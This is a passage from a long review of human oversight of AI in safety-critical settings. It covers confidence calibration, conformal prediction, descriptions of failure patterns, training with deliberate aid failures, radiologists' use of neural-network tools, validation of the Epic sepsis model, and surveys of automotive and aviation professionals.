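The reply does not work for the apartment formula, which was short, complete and accurate. And if common explanation methods are too poor to test fairly, manufacturers cannot rely on them in a safety case. A manufacturer could at least check whether users notice when an explanation makes no sense. If users respond to nonsensical explanations as they do to real ones, the real ones are not helping them judge the advice. The insulin researchers built in such a check by randomly shuffling the factors and their contributions in ten cases, without telling the doctors.

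A stronger reply is that people have little reason to study an explanation if checking the answer takes as long as working it out from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes, in which a simulated AI gave some wrong answers along with explanations. Mazes suit the test because people can check whether a drawn route hits a wall much faster than they can find the way out themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites this work as an example of how explanations can reduce overreliance.

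In many of these experiments, people could not check the advice without doing the task themselves. A heat map that highlights the correct lung does not show whether the cloudy area is pneumonia, so the doctor still has to read the X-ray. Someone who doubts the price given for an apartment still has to value the apartment. But a controller can check an advised heading against the red zones at a glance, and a flight crew can compare "crosswind 33 knots, limit 30" with the weather report. On this argument, constraint displays and reasons that people can check against an independent source have the best chance of helping people catch errors. MAHALO had a constraint display but tested it only on workable advice.

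However, an explanation that is quick to check is not enough by itself. Clinicians could see in a moment that a heat map had highlighted bones instead of lungs, yet the maps did not prevent most of the accuracy loss caused by the biased advice. Clinicians had to suspect an error before they would use the map to look for it. The same is true of the apartment formula, where anyone who stopped to think about the third bathroom could have worked out the mistake. A one-line message about the apartment, with no information about the model, got people to stop and think.

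## Experiments on confidence displays, error descriptions and training

Suppose a network checks camera images of a railway crossing for people on the track. It is right 98 per cent of the time by day and 58 per cent at night. Since 80 per cent of the images come from the daytime, it is right 90 per cent of the time overall. An operator looking at the same images is right 85 per cent of the time, day and night. An operator who always follows the network will therefore score 90 per cent. One who follows it by day and decides alone at night does better:

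0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 85 = 95.4 per cent

Following the rule removes more than half of the errors, and the operator doesn't need to know how the network reaches its answers. An operator who forgets the rule for half of the night-time images still scores 92.7 per cent.

The message about the unusual apartment also worked by telling people when to be suspicious. Designers can do the same by showing a confidence score with each answer, describing the cases in which the network often fails, or letting operators see its failures in training.

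### Calibrated confidence

If the network at the crossing reported 98 per cent confidence by day and 58 per cent at night, the operator could follow it whenever its score was above 85 and otherwise decide alone. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that the operator can read them as probabilities:

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

A useful confidence score has to separate easy cases from hard ones as well as being calibrated. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time and reports 90 per cent confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use its score to decide when to take over.

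*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that networks often give confident answers that are wrong. A common correction is temperature scaling. The last layer of a network produces a raw number for each label, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities. Developers first divide the raw numbers by a constant T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the network's record on labelled images kept out of training. If there are two labels and their raw numbers differ by 4, the network's confidence in the higher-ranked label is 98 per cent. With T = 2, it drops to 88 per cent. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the network still makes the same mistakes.

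The correction is reliable only in conditions like those in the labelled images. Suppose the network that always reports 90 per cent confidence is moved to a crossing where 60 per cent of the images are taken at night. It is now right 74 per cent of the time but still reports 90. Separate scores for day and night would stay accurate after this move, but they could fail in fog if the labelled images contained none. A display can therefore meet EASA's objective of indicating a confidence level and still mislead the operator when conditions change.

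### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis in which the set is {B, D}, two diseases, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. The method works as a wrapper around a model that developers have already trained. A common version has three steps:

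1. Developers take 99 labelled cases that the network has not trained on. For each case they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For each new case, the program lists every label whose error score would be 0.8 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

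If the network gives 0.55 to disease B, 0.35 to D and 0.10 to everything else, the patient's set is {B, D}. If it gives 0.92 to B, the set is {B}.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets are larger. Requiring more certainty also makes them larger.

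The 95 per cent is an average over all cases. At the railway crossing, if 20 per cent of images were taken at night, sets could reach that average by containing the right answer for every daytime image but only 75 per cent of night-time ones. If the night-time share rose to 60 per cent, the average would fall to 85 per cent. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* interprets its example as a 95 per cent probability that the disease is B or D, but a doctor should not read the set that way for an individual patient, who may belong to a group that the network handles badly. Developers can calculate separate limits for day and night if they know that this division matters.

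*Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) warns that differences between hospitals' data could affect the guarantee and calls for randomised trials with radiologists.

It is also unclear how a person should use a prediction set. The set {pneumonia, heart failure} doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely, yet a doctor has to choose a treatment. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a set is underdefined for this reason, whereas a decision-maker can directly combine a calibrated probability with the harm each mistake would do.

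### What people do with this information

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and more often reversed their first response when it was not working. They also estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

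Few experiments in this field have tested operators and systems so similar to those a regulator cares about. The participants were professional pilots, the aid was a neural network, and McGuirl and Sarter counted stalls instead of asking for ratings. But each group had only 15 pilots, and a display that kept showing high confidence while the network was failing would probably have had the opposite effect.

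Results from other tasks are more mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw an AI's confidence followed its advice more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. People who saw a chart of the AI's past performance still tended to follow wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, where people answered questions with AI partners, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent, which fits the idea that people benefit from reasons they can check.

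People also misjudge probabilities even when the score is accurate. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people give too little weight to high probabilities and too much to low ones. By the best-known estimate, they treat a 90 per cent chance of a gain roughly as if it were 71 per cent. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when calibrated scores were adjusted to allow for this.

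This adjustment may become less useful as people learn to interpret the scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people used an AI whose confidence scores were too high, too low, or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. They improved steadily with practice in every condition. An operator who had learned how accurate the AI was when it displayed 90 would no longer need the adjustment, and might then correct for the same error a second time. But this learning depends on feedback, which is scarce in many operators' jobs.

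The best evidence on prediction sets comes from a preregistered randomised trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee and contained the right answer equally often. The benefit presumably came from the varying size of the conformal sets, which let people see when a case was hard. The comparison doesn't show whether a set is better than one answer with a calibrated score.

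### Telling people where the network fails

An operator has to read a confidence score every time, but can remember a behaviour description such as "this system often misses people at night". Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions on 225 online workers, who looked for fake hotel reviews, sorted satellite images or identified birds. Each person did one task, either alone, with an AI's answers, or with both the answers and descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

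The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases in one difficult group, and one of five in another. For the difficult cases, people in the third condition saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Task | People with AI and descriptions, compared with people alone | Did they beat the AI alone? |
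|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | More accurate, by between 6 and 22 percentage points | No |
| Satellite images | No significant difference; people alone were already about 90 per cent accurate | Not from the descriptions |
| Birds | More accurate, by between 0 and 16 percentage points | Yes |

Descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, compared with the AI's answers alone. They helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People could tell the species apart without help but did worse when they saw the AI's answers, because they relied on them too much. A description that warned them reduced this overreliance, and their accuracy recovered.

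People can fail to use a description, as the review task shows. Each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was only 20 per cent accurate, people could have been right 80 per cent of the time by reversing its answer. People working alone were right 56 per cent of the time across the whole task. Yet descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy on the reviews where the AI was usually wrong. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI. A plain instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage.

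A description of a network's known failures can protect operators until developers fix the network. Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing it can be difficult, because the right training data may be expensive or hard to find, and engineers who repair one weakness often cause another.

### Learned rules

Cabrera and colleagues chose the difficult groups themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to find such groups automatically and teach people about them before they started work. In an earlier experiment, Mozannar and other colleagues had asked people to work out an AI's strengths and weaknesses from examples. Only half of the people described them correctly, and that half performed significantly better.

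The new method starts with records of what people answered alone and when they relied on the AI. A program represents each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together, and searches for regions where people's habits cost the most accuracy:

gain from a rule = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule

A language model then describes each region in words. The program looks for images that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description. For example, the language model changed "the highway during the night" to describe uncongested highways at night after the program found a busy city street that matched the first version too well.

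During onboarding, people judged an example from each region and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the rule, the success rates and more examples, and repeated any lesson they had got wrong. Some participants saw the rules as live recommendations while they worked, either in addition to onboarding or instead of it. The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road images, and the second was to answer multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, a now outdated language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

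| Condition | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| The same, after onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| The same, with live recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| The same, with both | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Of these aids, only onboarding on traffic lights had a significant benefit, a gain of 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Mozannar and colleagues attribute the gain to the learned rules and not just to practice, because people given a simpler form of onboarding, with regions from another method, did not do significantly better than people who had the AI but no onboarding. But the group with simpler onboarding scored 80.4 per cent, and the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of onboarding is about as large as its standard error, so the experiment can't show which works better.

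In the question-answering task, GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes indicated that it could not answer, so people may have learned little more from onboarding. Adding recommendations to onboarding raised the share of traffic-light images on which people pressed the "use AI" button from 25.5 to 66.5 per cent, but did not improve their accuracy.

Everyone in the study, with or without onboarding, received a card listing the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image. For traffic lights, the card gave 90 per cent for images with more than five lights and 62 per cent for images with one to four. A person who doesn't yet know whether an image contains a light can't use those figures. Conditions such as "at night" or "in snow" are more helpful, because an operator can recognise them before knowing the answer.

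### Meeting failures in training

Safety instructors can also let operators experience a system's failures in a simulator. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) built on an experiment that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported in 2006. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that failures were possible. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the life-support system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

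The 2008 experiment tested the reverse case with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, half of them also experienced two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

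| Error in the test | Trained with missed alarms | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the fault at the first missed alarm | 18 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Failed to notice the fault at the second missed alarm | 18 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About the same in both groups: 74 per cent overall | |

The warning alone had little effect. From one missed alarm during the test, the second group learned almost everything that the first had learned in training. But neither group applied what it learned about alarms to diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, since operators should be able to distrust one function and trust another. They conclude that training has to include failures of every function.

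Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to reject it.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used the same simulation with 88 students to study the combined effect of good and bad experiences. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not received the early wrong diagnosis followed the final one (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent).

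The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who experienced the early failure checked 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings and the others checked 92.0 per cent. This gap did not narrow. The early-failure group's trust in the aid gradually recovered but remained lower than that of the others. Reichenbach and colleagues asked the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis what they had seen. Six had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

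Two hours is short compared with the two years an operator may wait for a failure. In a similar simulation, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took the test a week later. Those whose training had included only missed faults were still very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes more pessimistically that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts are as susceptible to it as novices. The experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some trained students still made errors. But they suggest that training can greatly reduce a particular error if people have encountered that kind of failure before.

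Engineering students in a four-hour practice session are a poor substitute for professionals with years of habits. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when they saw wrong suggestions. They had in effect received the opposite training, because the experimenters had shown them correct suggestions first to establish the system's credibility. Researchers could easily repeat that experiment with two obvious errors among the first ten suggestions.

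Medical researchers increasingly recommend such training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, proposes running simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and having clinicians make an initial assessment before they see the advice. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that young pathologists were most vulnerable to overreliance. It recommends confidence scores but adds that their effect on training would need a dedicated long-term study. The experiments with students support trying these proposals but do not show that the training works on clinicians.

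### Unknown failures and changed models

Somebody has to know the failure pattern before any of these aids can convey it. Confidence scores need labelled cases from the conditions in which the system will work, and an instructor can only simulate failures that somebody has thought of. Automatic searches may help find the pattern, but Mozannar and colleagues' checks show how difficult this is. They simulated an AI and people with known strengths and weaknesses, then measured how well their program recovered the regions they had planted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for questions. The regions it found in real data still helped people with traffic lights, so an incomplete search can be useful. However, an operator who has learned ten rules may assume they cover every failure.

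A pattern can also change after the operator has learned it. Suppose an update makes the network at the railway crossing right 97 per cent of the time by day and 95 per cent at night. Its overall accuracy rises from 90 to 96.6 per cent. An operator who still follows it by day and decides alone at night now scores:

0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 85 = 94.6 per cent

This is lower than the 95.4 per cent before the update, and lower than the new network would achieve by itself. The update improved the network but made the operator's decisions slightly worse, because a rule that used to be correct is now wrong. The effect is more dangerous if the update introduces errors in cases where the operator has learned to trust the network.

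*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the operator's knowledge as a function that marks whether to trust the network's output on each input, and recommends that developers keep updates compatible with it. One way to measure compatibility is the share of cases the old network got right that the new one also gets right. Developers can raise this share by penalising new errors more heavily during training, though this may reduce average accuracy.

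Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new behaviour descriptions with each update. That is easy when the description is a line of text on a screen. But an operator who learned to distrust the network at night by watching it miss people in a simulator would have to unlearn that habit if an update fixed the problem. The Berlin experiments did not test whether operators can do this, because the aid never improved.

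## Field studies and surveys of operators and engineers

Researchers who go into workplaces can see how people use a system under real working conditions, but they usually can't tell which judgments were right. A radiologist, for example, may assess 100 patients in a day and may never find out which conclusions were mistaken. In the Berlin simulator, by contrast, the students supervised one machine, and the experimenters knew which of its diagnoses were wrong.

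### Radiologists and three neural networks

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina followed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, starting in January 2019, and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses.

Each department used a tool built on neural networks. All three tools had performed well in published tests, and none gave reasons for its results. The radiologists reached their own conclusion before looking at the tool's, and the two differed in most of the cases that the researchers observed.

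| Department | What the tool showed | What radiologists usually did when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules on a CT scan | Examined each marked spot, and often changed their conclusion |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious areas on a mammogram | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
| Bone age | An age in years and months, from an X-ray of a child's hand | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their own estimate |

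The lung radiologists zoomed in on each spot the tool had marked and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan to distinguish nodules, which end abruptly, from blood vessels, which continue from slice to slice. They also changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One of them found three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When the tool broke down one afternoon, a colleague set her case aside to wait for it, then reluctantly wrote her report without it.

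The radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues never learned why the network had marked a spot. They checked the spot against other evidence, much as a controller can check an advised heading against the red zones on a display. The researchers call this "interrogating" the AI. Their finding suggests that a quick, independent way to check a result can matter more than the reasons behind it.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per patient. Their tool marked many harmless calcium deposits and scars, and after years of this, they treated most marks as false alarms. An extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and 40 minutes to the day.

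The bone-age radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool because they thought a computer should be good at matching patterns. They normally compared a child's X-ray with a textbook containing one picture for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "6 years 4 months", and they had no way to check the months. They wondered whether it was relying on the wrist, which some of them trusted less than the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues found in published papers that the underlying algorithm could produce heat maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Such an explanation might have helped, since the radiologists already knew which bones they would distrust.

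### Why only one department checked

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three likely reasons for the difference: how much the tool could reduce the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. Radiologists reading a CT scan can explore many slices and settings, while those assessing bone age work from one X-ray.

The three departments differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't show how much each reason mattered. The shortage of time and the many false alarms better explain what happened in the breast department. A lack of other evidence does not explain it, because radiologists there had several views of each breast and often earlier mammograms too. The lung radiologists were also under pressure to work fast, but they thought the tool was worth the extra time because it sometimes found a nodule they had overlooked.

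Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot conclude from their study that the lung department used its tool well and the other two used theirs badly. A breast radiologist called one patient back because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a second radiologist then judged the spot benign. Relying on the tool would have spared that patient an appointment, but in another case it might have led to a missed cancer. The hospital lacked the long-term outcomes needed to tell whether relying on the tool was better overall. Lebovitz and colleagues also warn that radiologists who routinely change their minds to agree with a tool may start to repeat its errors.

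Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose separate roles for AI and radiologists in response to such problems. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar thinks the profession is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles could save the time radiologists now spend settling disagreements. But if the AI reads some scans alone, nobody is there to catch its mistakes, so the hospital needs much stronger evidence about the network.

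### A sepsis alarm with an unknown record

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

The model's first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The model is not a neural network, but it is proprietary, so doctors and nurses knew little more about how it worked than the radiologists knew about their networks. They most needed to know how many cases it missed and how many of its alerts were false.

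Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic sepsis model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the standard threshold, the model detected 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats these figures. Because the model missed most patients with sepsis, nurses could not safely take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

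The burden looks even heavier if staff reassess a patient at every alert and want to find sepsis that will develop within four hours. They would then have to evaluate 109 patients for each case, a figure repeated in an article in Hospital Pharmacy Europe. The article also reported that the model identified 63 per cent of sepsis cases, compared with its maker's figure of 76 to 83 per cent. Those percentages are actually values of the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. A pharmacist who relied on the article would have thought the alarm caught nearly twice as many cases as it did.

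Epic and the University of Michigan reported different accuracy figures for Epic's sepsis model partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by that order comes too late to be useful.

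The model's performance also varied between hospitals, and was worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An average for all hospitals would therefore have misled staff in the hospitals with the sickest patients.

### The second version

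In 2022 Epic released a new version, built from decision trees, that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It was better than the first version at every site and on every measure. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it could score.

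| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases that began before the model could give a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites, so a doctor who changes hospitals has to relearn what the scores mean.

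As the last row shows, the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all cases, which is the figure emergency staff need.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result also depends on the evaluation method. Tuttle and colleagues ran the new version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston without showing its scores to staff. The usual method takes one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. With this method, the AUC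 was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though it doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think an early false alarm often silences a later correct one. Their result comes from one health system and a version of the model not adjusted to its patients, so it may not hold elsewhere. Still, a hospital would be unwise to mute alerts without checking the effect in its own records.

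In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts improved patient outcomes.

### Time, authority and information

The radiologists and the sepsis teams all had the final say over individual patients. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, having the final say may not be enough, because a person who reviews every output but catches no errors is not providing effective oversight.

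The paper divides the conditions for effective oversight into human ones, such as knowledge and motivation; technical ones, such as a usable display; and organisational ones, such as time, resources and clear responsibilities. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The paper is a proposal that grew out of a 2025 research seminar and does not measure oversight in any workplace, but its categories help to show what was missing in the hospitals.

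Radiologists in the breast department had the least time. They could overrule any mark, and constantly did, but they were not free to spend an extra minute on each patient. The AI also produced an assessment for every patient, whereas radiologists normally ask a colleague only when they are in doubt. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may therefore find that using it carefully takes longer.

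The sepsis teams mainly lacked information. A nurse who dismisses a false alert sees one patient, and cannot tell from a single shift that seven out of eight flagged patients do not have sepsis. Gaube and colleagues assign the job of finding such patterns to a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, in which developers or safety officers study results from many patients and can retrain or redesign the system. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, so this oversight is often missing when staff first need its results.

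Aviation regulators have begun to ask about these conditions. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA told other authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. It suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how the applicants will detect misuse and declining performance after approval. The breast department shows why the first question matters. On paper, a trained specialist reviewed every mark the network made, so an assessor would have found the problem only by asking how many minutes the specialist had.

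### Swedish engineers and the car safety standard

Engineers are short of information much earlier, when they must decide what evidence would make a network acceptable. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. They also reviewed 64 papers and, in summer 2017, surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 in the car industry and 14 in aerospace.

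The workshops used the example of a camera that detects animals on the road. The participants agreed that the detector had to be robust in rain, dusk and glare, but they often used "robust" to mean little more than "something you can trust". They also wondered whether a truck maker could train a network on images from cars, whose cameras sit much lower.

Like the clause-by-clause study of ISO 26262, the workshops concluded that the standard did not fit neural networks. The participants' questions show where they got stuck:

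- Is a network a single unit of software or a larger component?
- How much test coverage is enough for a network?
- Which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements?
- Can engineers treat a wrong label as a hardware failure?

The last question is a clever attempt to fit neural networks into the existing rules. ISO 26262 sets target rates for hardware failures, so a network could have an allowed error rate too. But a network's mistakes are not random in the way many hardware failures are, so a car that passes the same badly lit crossing every evening may make the same mistake there repeatedly.

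In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents expected machine learning to be important in their organisation's safety-critical products, and only ten thought their organisation was well prepared for it. The respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising solution, but researchers had written mostly about mathematical proof, control theory and statistical methods. None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed how to specify requirements, the gap that Goodloe considers fundamental.

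The workshop participants favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that detects images unlike the training data and hands control to conventional software. This would let engineers apply the old standard to the software that takes over, but the monitor would still have to recognise unfamiliar images. Borg and colleagues also observed that the safety arguments for automated features already on sale all relied on a driver taking over in a critical situation, but the crash investigations show that drivers cannot always be relied on to do so.

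Borg and colleagues recruited their 49 survey respondents through their project's contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The figures on preparedness are now nine years old, and ISO/PAS 8800 has since addressed some of the questions. The survey is better evidence of what puzzled engineers in 2017 than of which methods work, because respondents who called simulation promising were not reporting that it had found more faults.

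### Aviation professionals on AI and ethics

Aviation professionals who would work with AI were just as uncertain when EASA surveyed them. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on the survey, which 231 professionals answered over three weeks ending in January 2024. EASA (2025) released the results 20 months later. More than three quarters of the respondents had over ten years' experience, and about the same share worked directly with AI.

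Participants read eight invented situations and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The average across all ratings was 4.4, just above the midpoint. Trust was the lowest of the three, at 4.28. The overall average could mean that most people were lukewarm or that enthusiasts and opponents balanced each other, and the two cases would need to be addressed differently.

Respondents were least positive about a system that takes over an air traffic controller's role, rating their comfort with it at 3.62 on average. They expected controllers to lose their skills and be unable to recover manually if the system failed, which is Bainbridge's argument from 1983. They also disliked a system that monitors a pilot's body to estimate workload. They were most positive about a system that assigns airlines to terminals, where a mistake is unlikely to endanger anyone. A system that could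 start a go-around by itself, abandoning a landing to try again, scored 4.46.

Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 per cent) rejected at least one situation, although the report's summary gives the figure as two thirds. This does not necessarily mean that opposition was widespread, because each person had eight chances to object. If the answers were independent, a rejection rate of only 16 per cent per situation would produce the same result.

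Support for regulation was much clearer, at 80 per cent or more in every situation where the survey asked about it. When a person and an AI system work together, 34 per cent of respondents said the organisation that deploys the system should be responsible, and 13 per cent said the person using it should be. For accountability, the figures were 39 and 6 per cent. Most respondents came from the industry, so they had an interest in the answer. But their answers are consistent with the hospital evidence, where the organisation decided how much time and information its staff had.

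### What people say and what they do

Surveys of attitudes can miss the behaviour that matters for safety. Lebovitz and colleagues found no significant differences in attitudes towards AI between the three radiology departments. A questionnaire would probably have shown three similar groups of specialists, all open to new technology, and missed that only one regularly examined the tool's results.

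Stated trust is also ambiguous. A pilot who gives a system 6 out of 7 for trust may have learned when it is reliable, or may have stopped checking it. EASA's respondents rated situations they had not experienced, so their answers are even weaker evidence of what they would notice in a cockpit. On average they rated their understanding of AI in aviation as good (3.5 on a five-point scale), but nobody tested it. In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the model were worse at catching its most obvious mistake.

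Researchers can sometimes check operators' beliefs against records. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied remotely operated vehicles that bury power cables in the seabed. Four experts listed seven factors, including steering, higher speed and boulders, that they suspected of causing sudden, harmful loads on the part that guides the cable. Scaramuzza and Tamburri turned these beliefs into quantities that a simple, readable model could use, then checked whether each had a consistent effect from cable to cable. This check can show operators that a suspected cause has no consistent effect, which a questionnaire about their confidence would not.

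Their model predicts harmful loads up to three minutes ahead, and they estimate that its advice would cut lost working time by 11 per cent. They calculated this by replaying the advice against records of past work, which assumes that operators would have followed it. That assumption may be wrong, given the radiologists who ignored two of their three tools.

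## Trial safety cases for neural networks

A manufacturer who wants to put a neural network in an aircraft or a car has to turn all these kinds of evidence into an argument that a regulator will accept. Developers have two processes for building that argument, EASA's learning assurance and a University of York method called AMLAS. Researchers have tried these ideas on a braking system, a landing system and a collision-avoidance system, and published enough detail for outsiders to check the results.

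### Learning assurance and AMLAS

Engineers often draw conventional software development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing each layer against the one it came from. EASA turns the V into a W by adding steps in the middle for the neural network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work through these steps and the evidence each must produce. Developers prepare the data and show that it represents the intended operating conditions. They plan the training, train the network, and verify it. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

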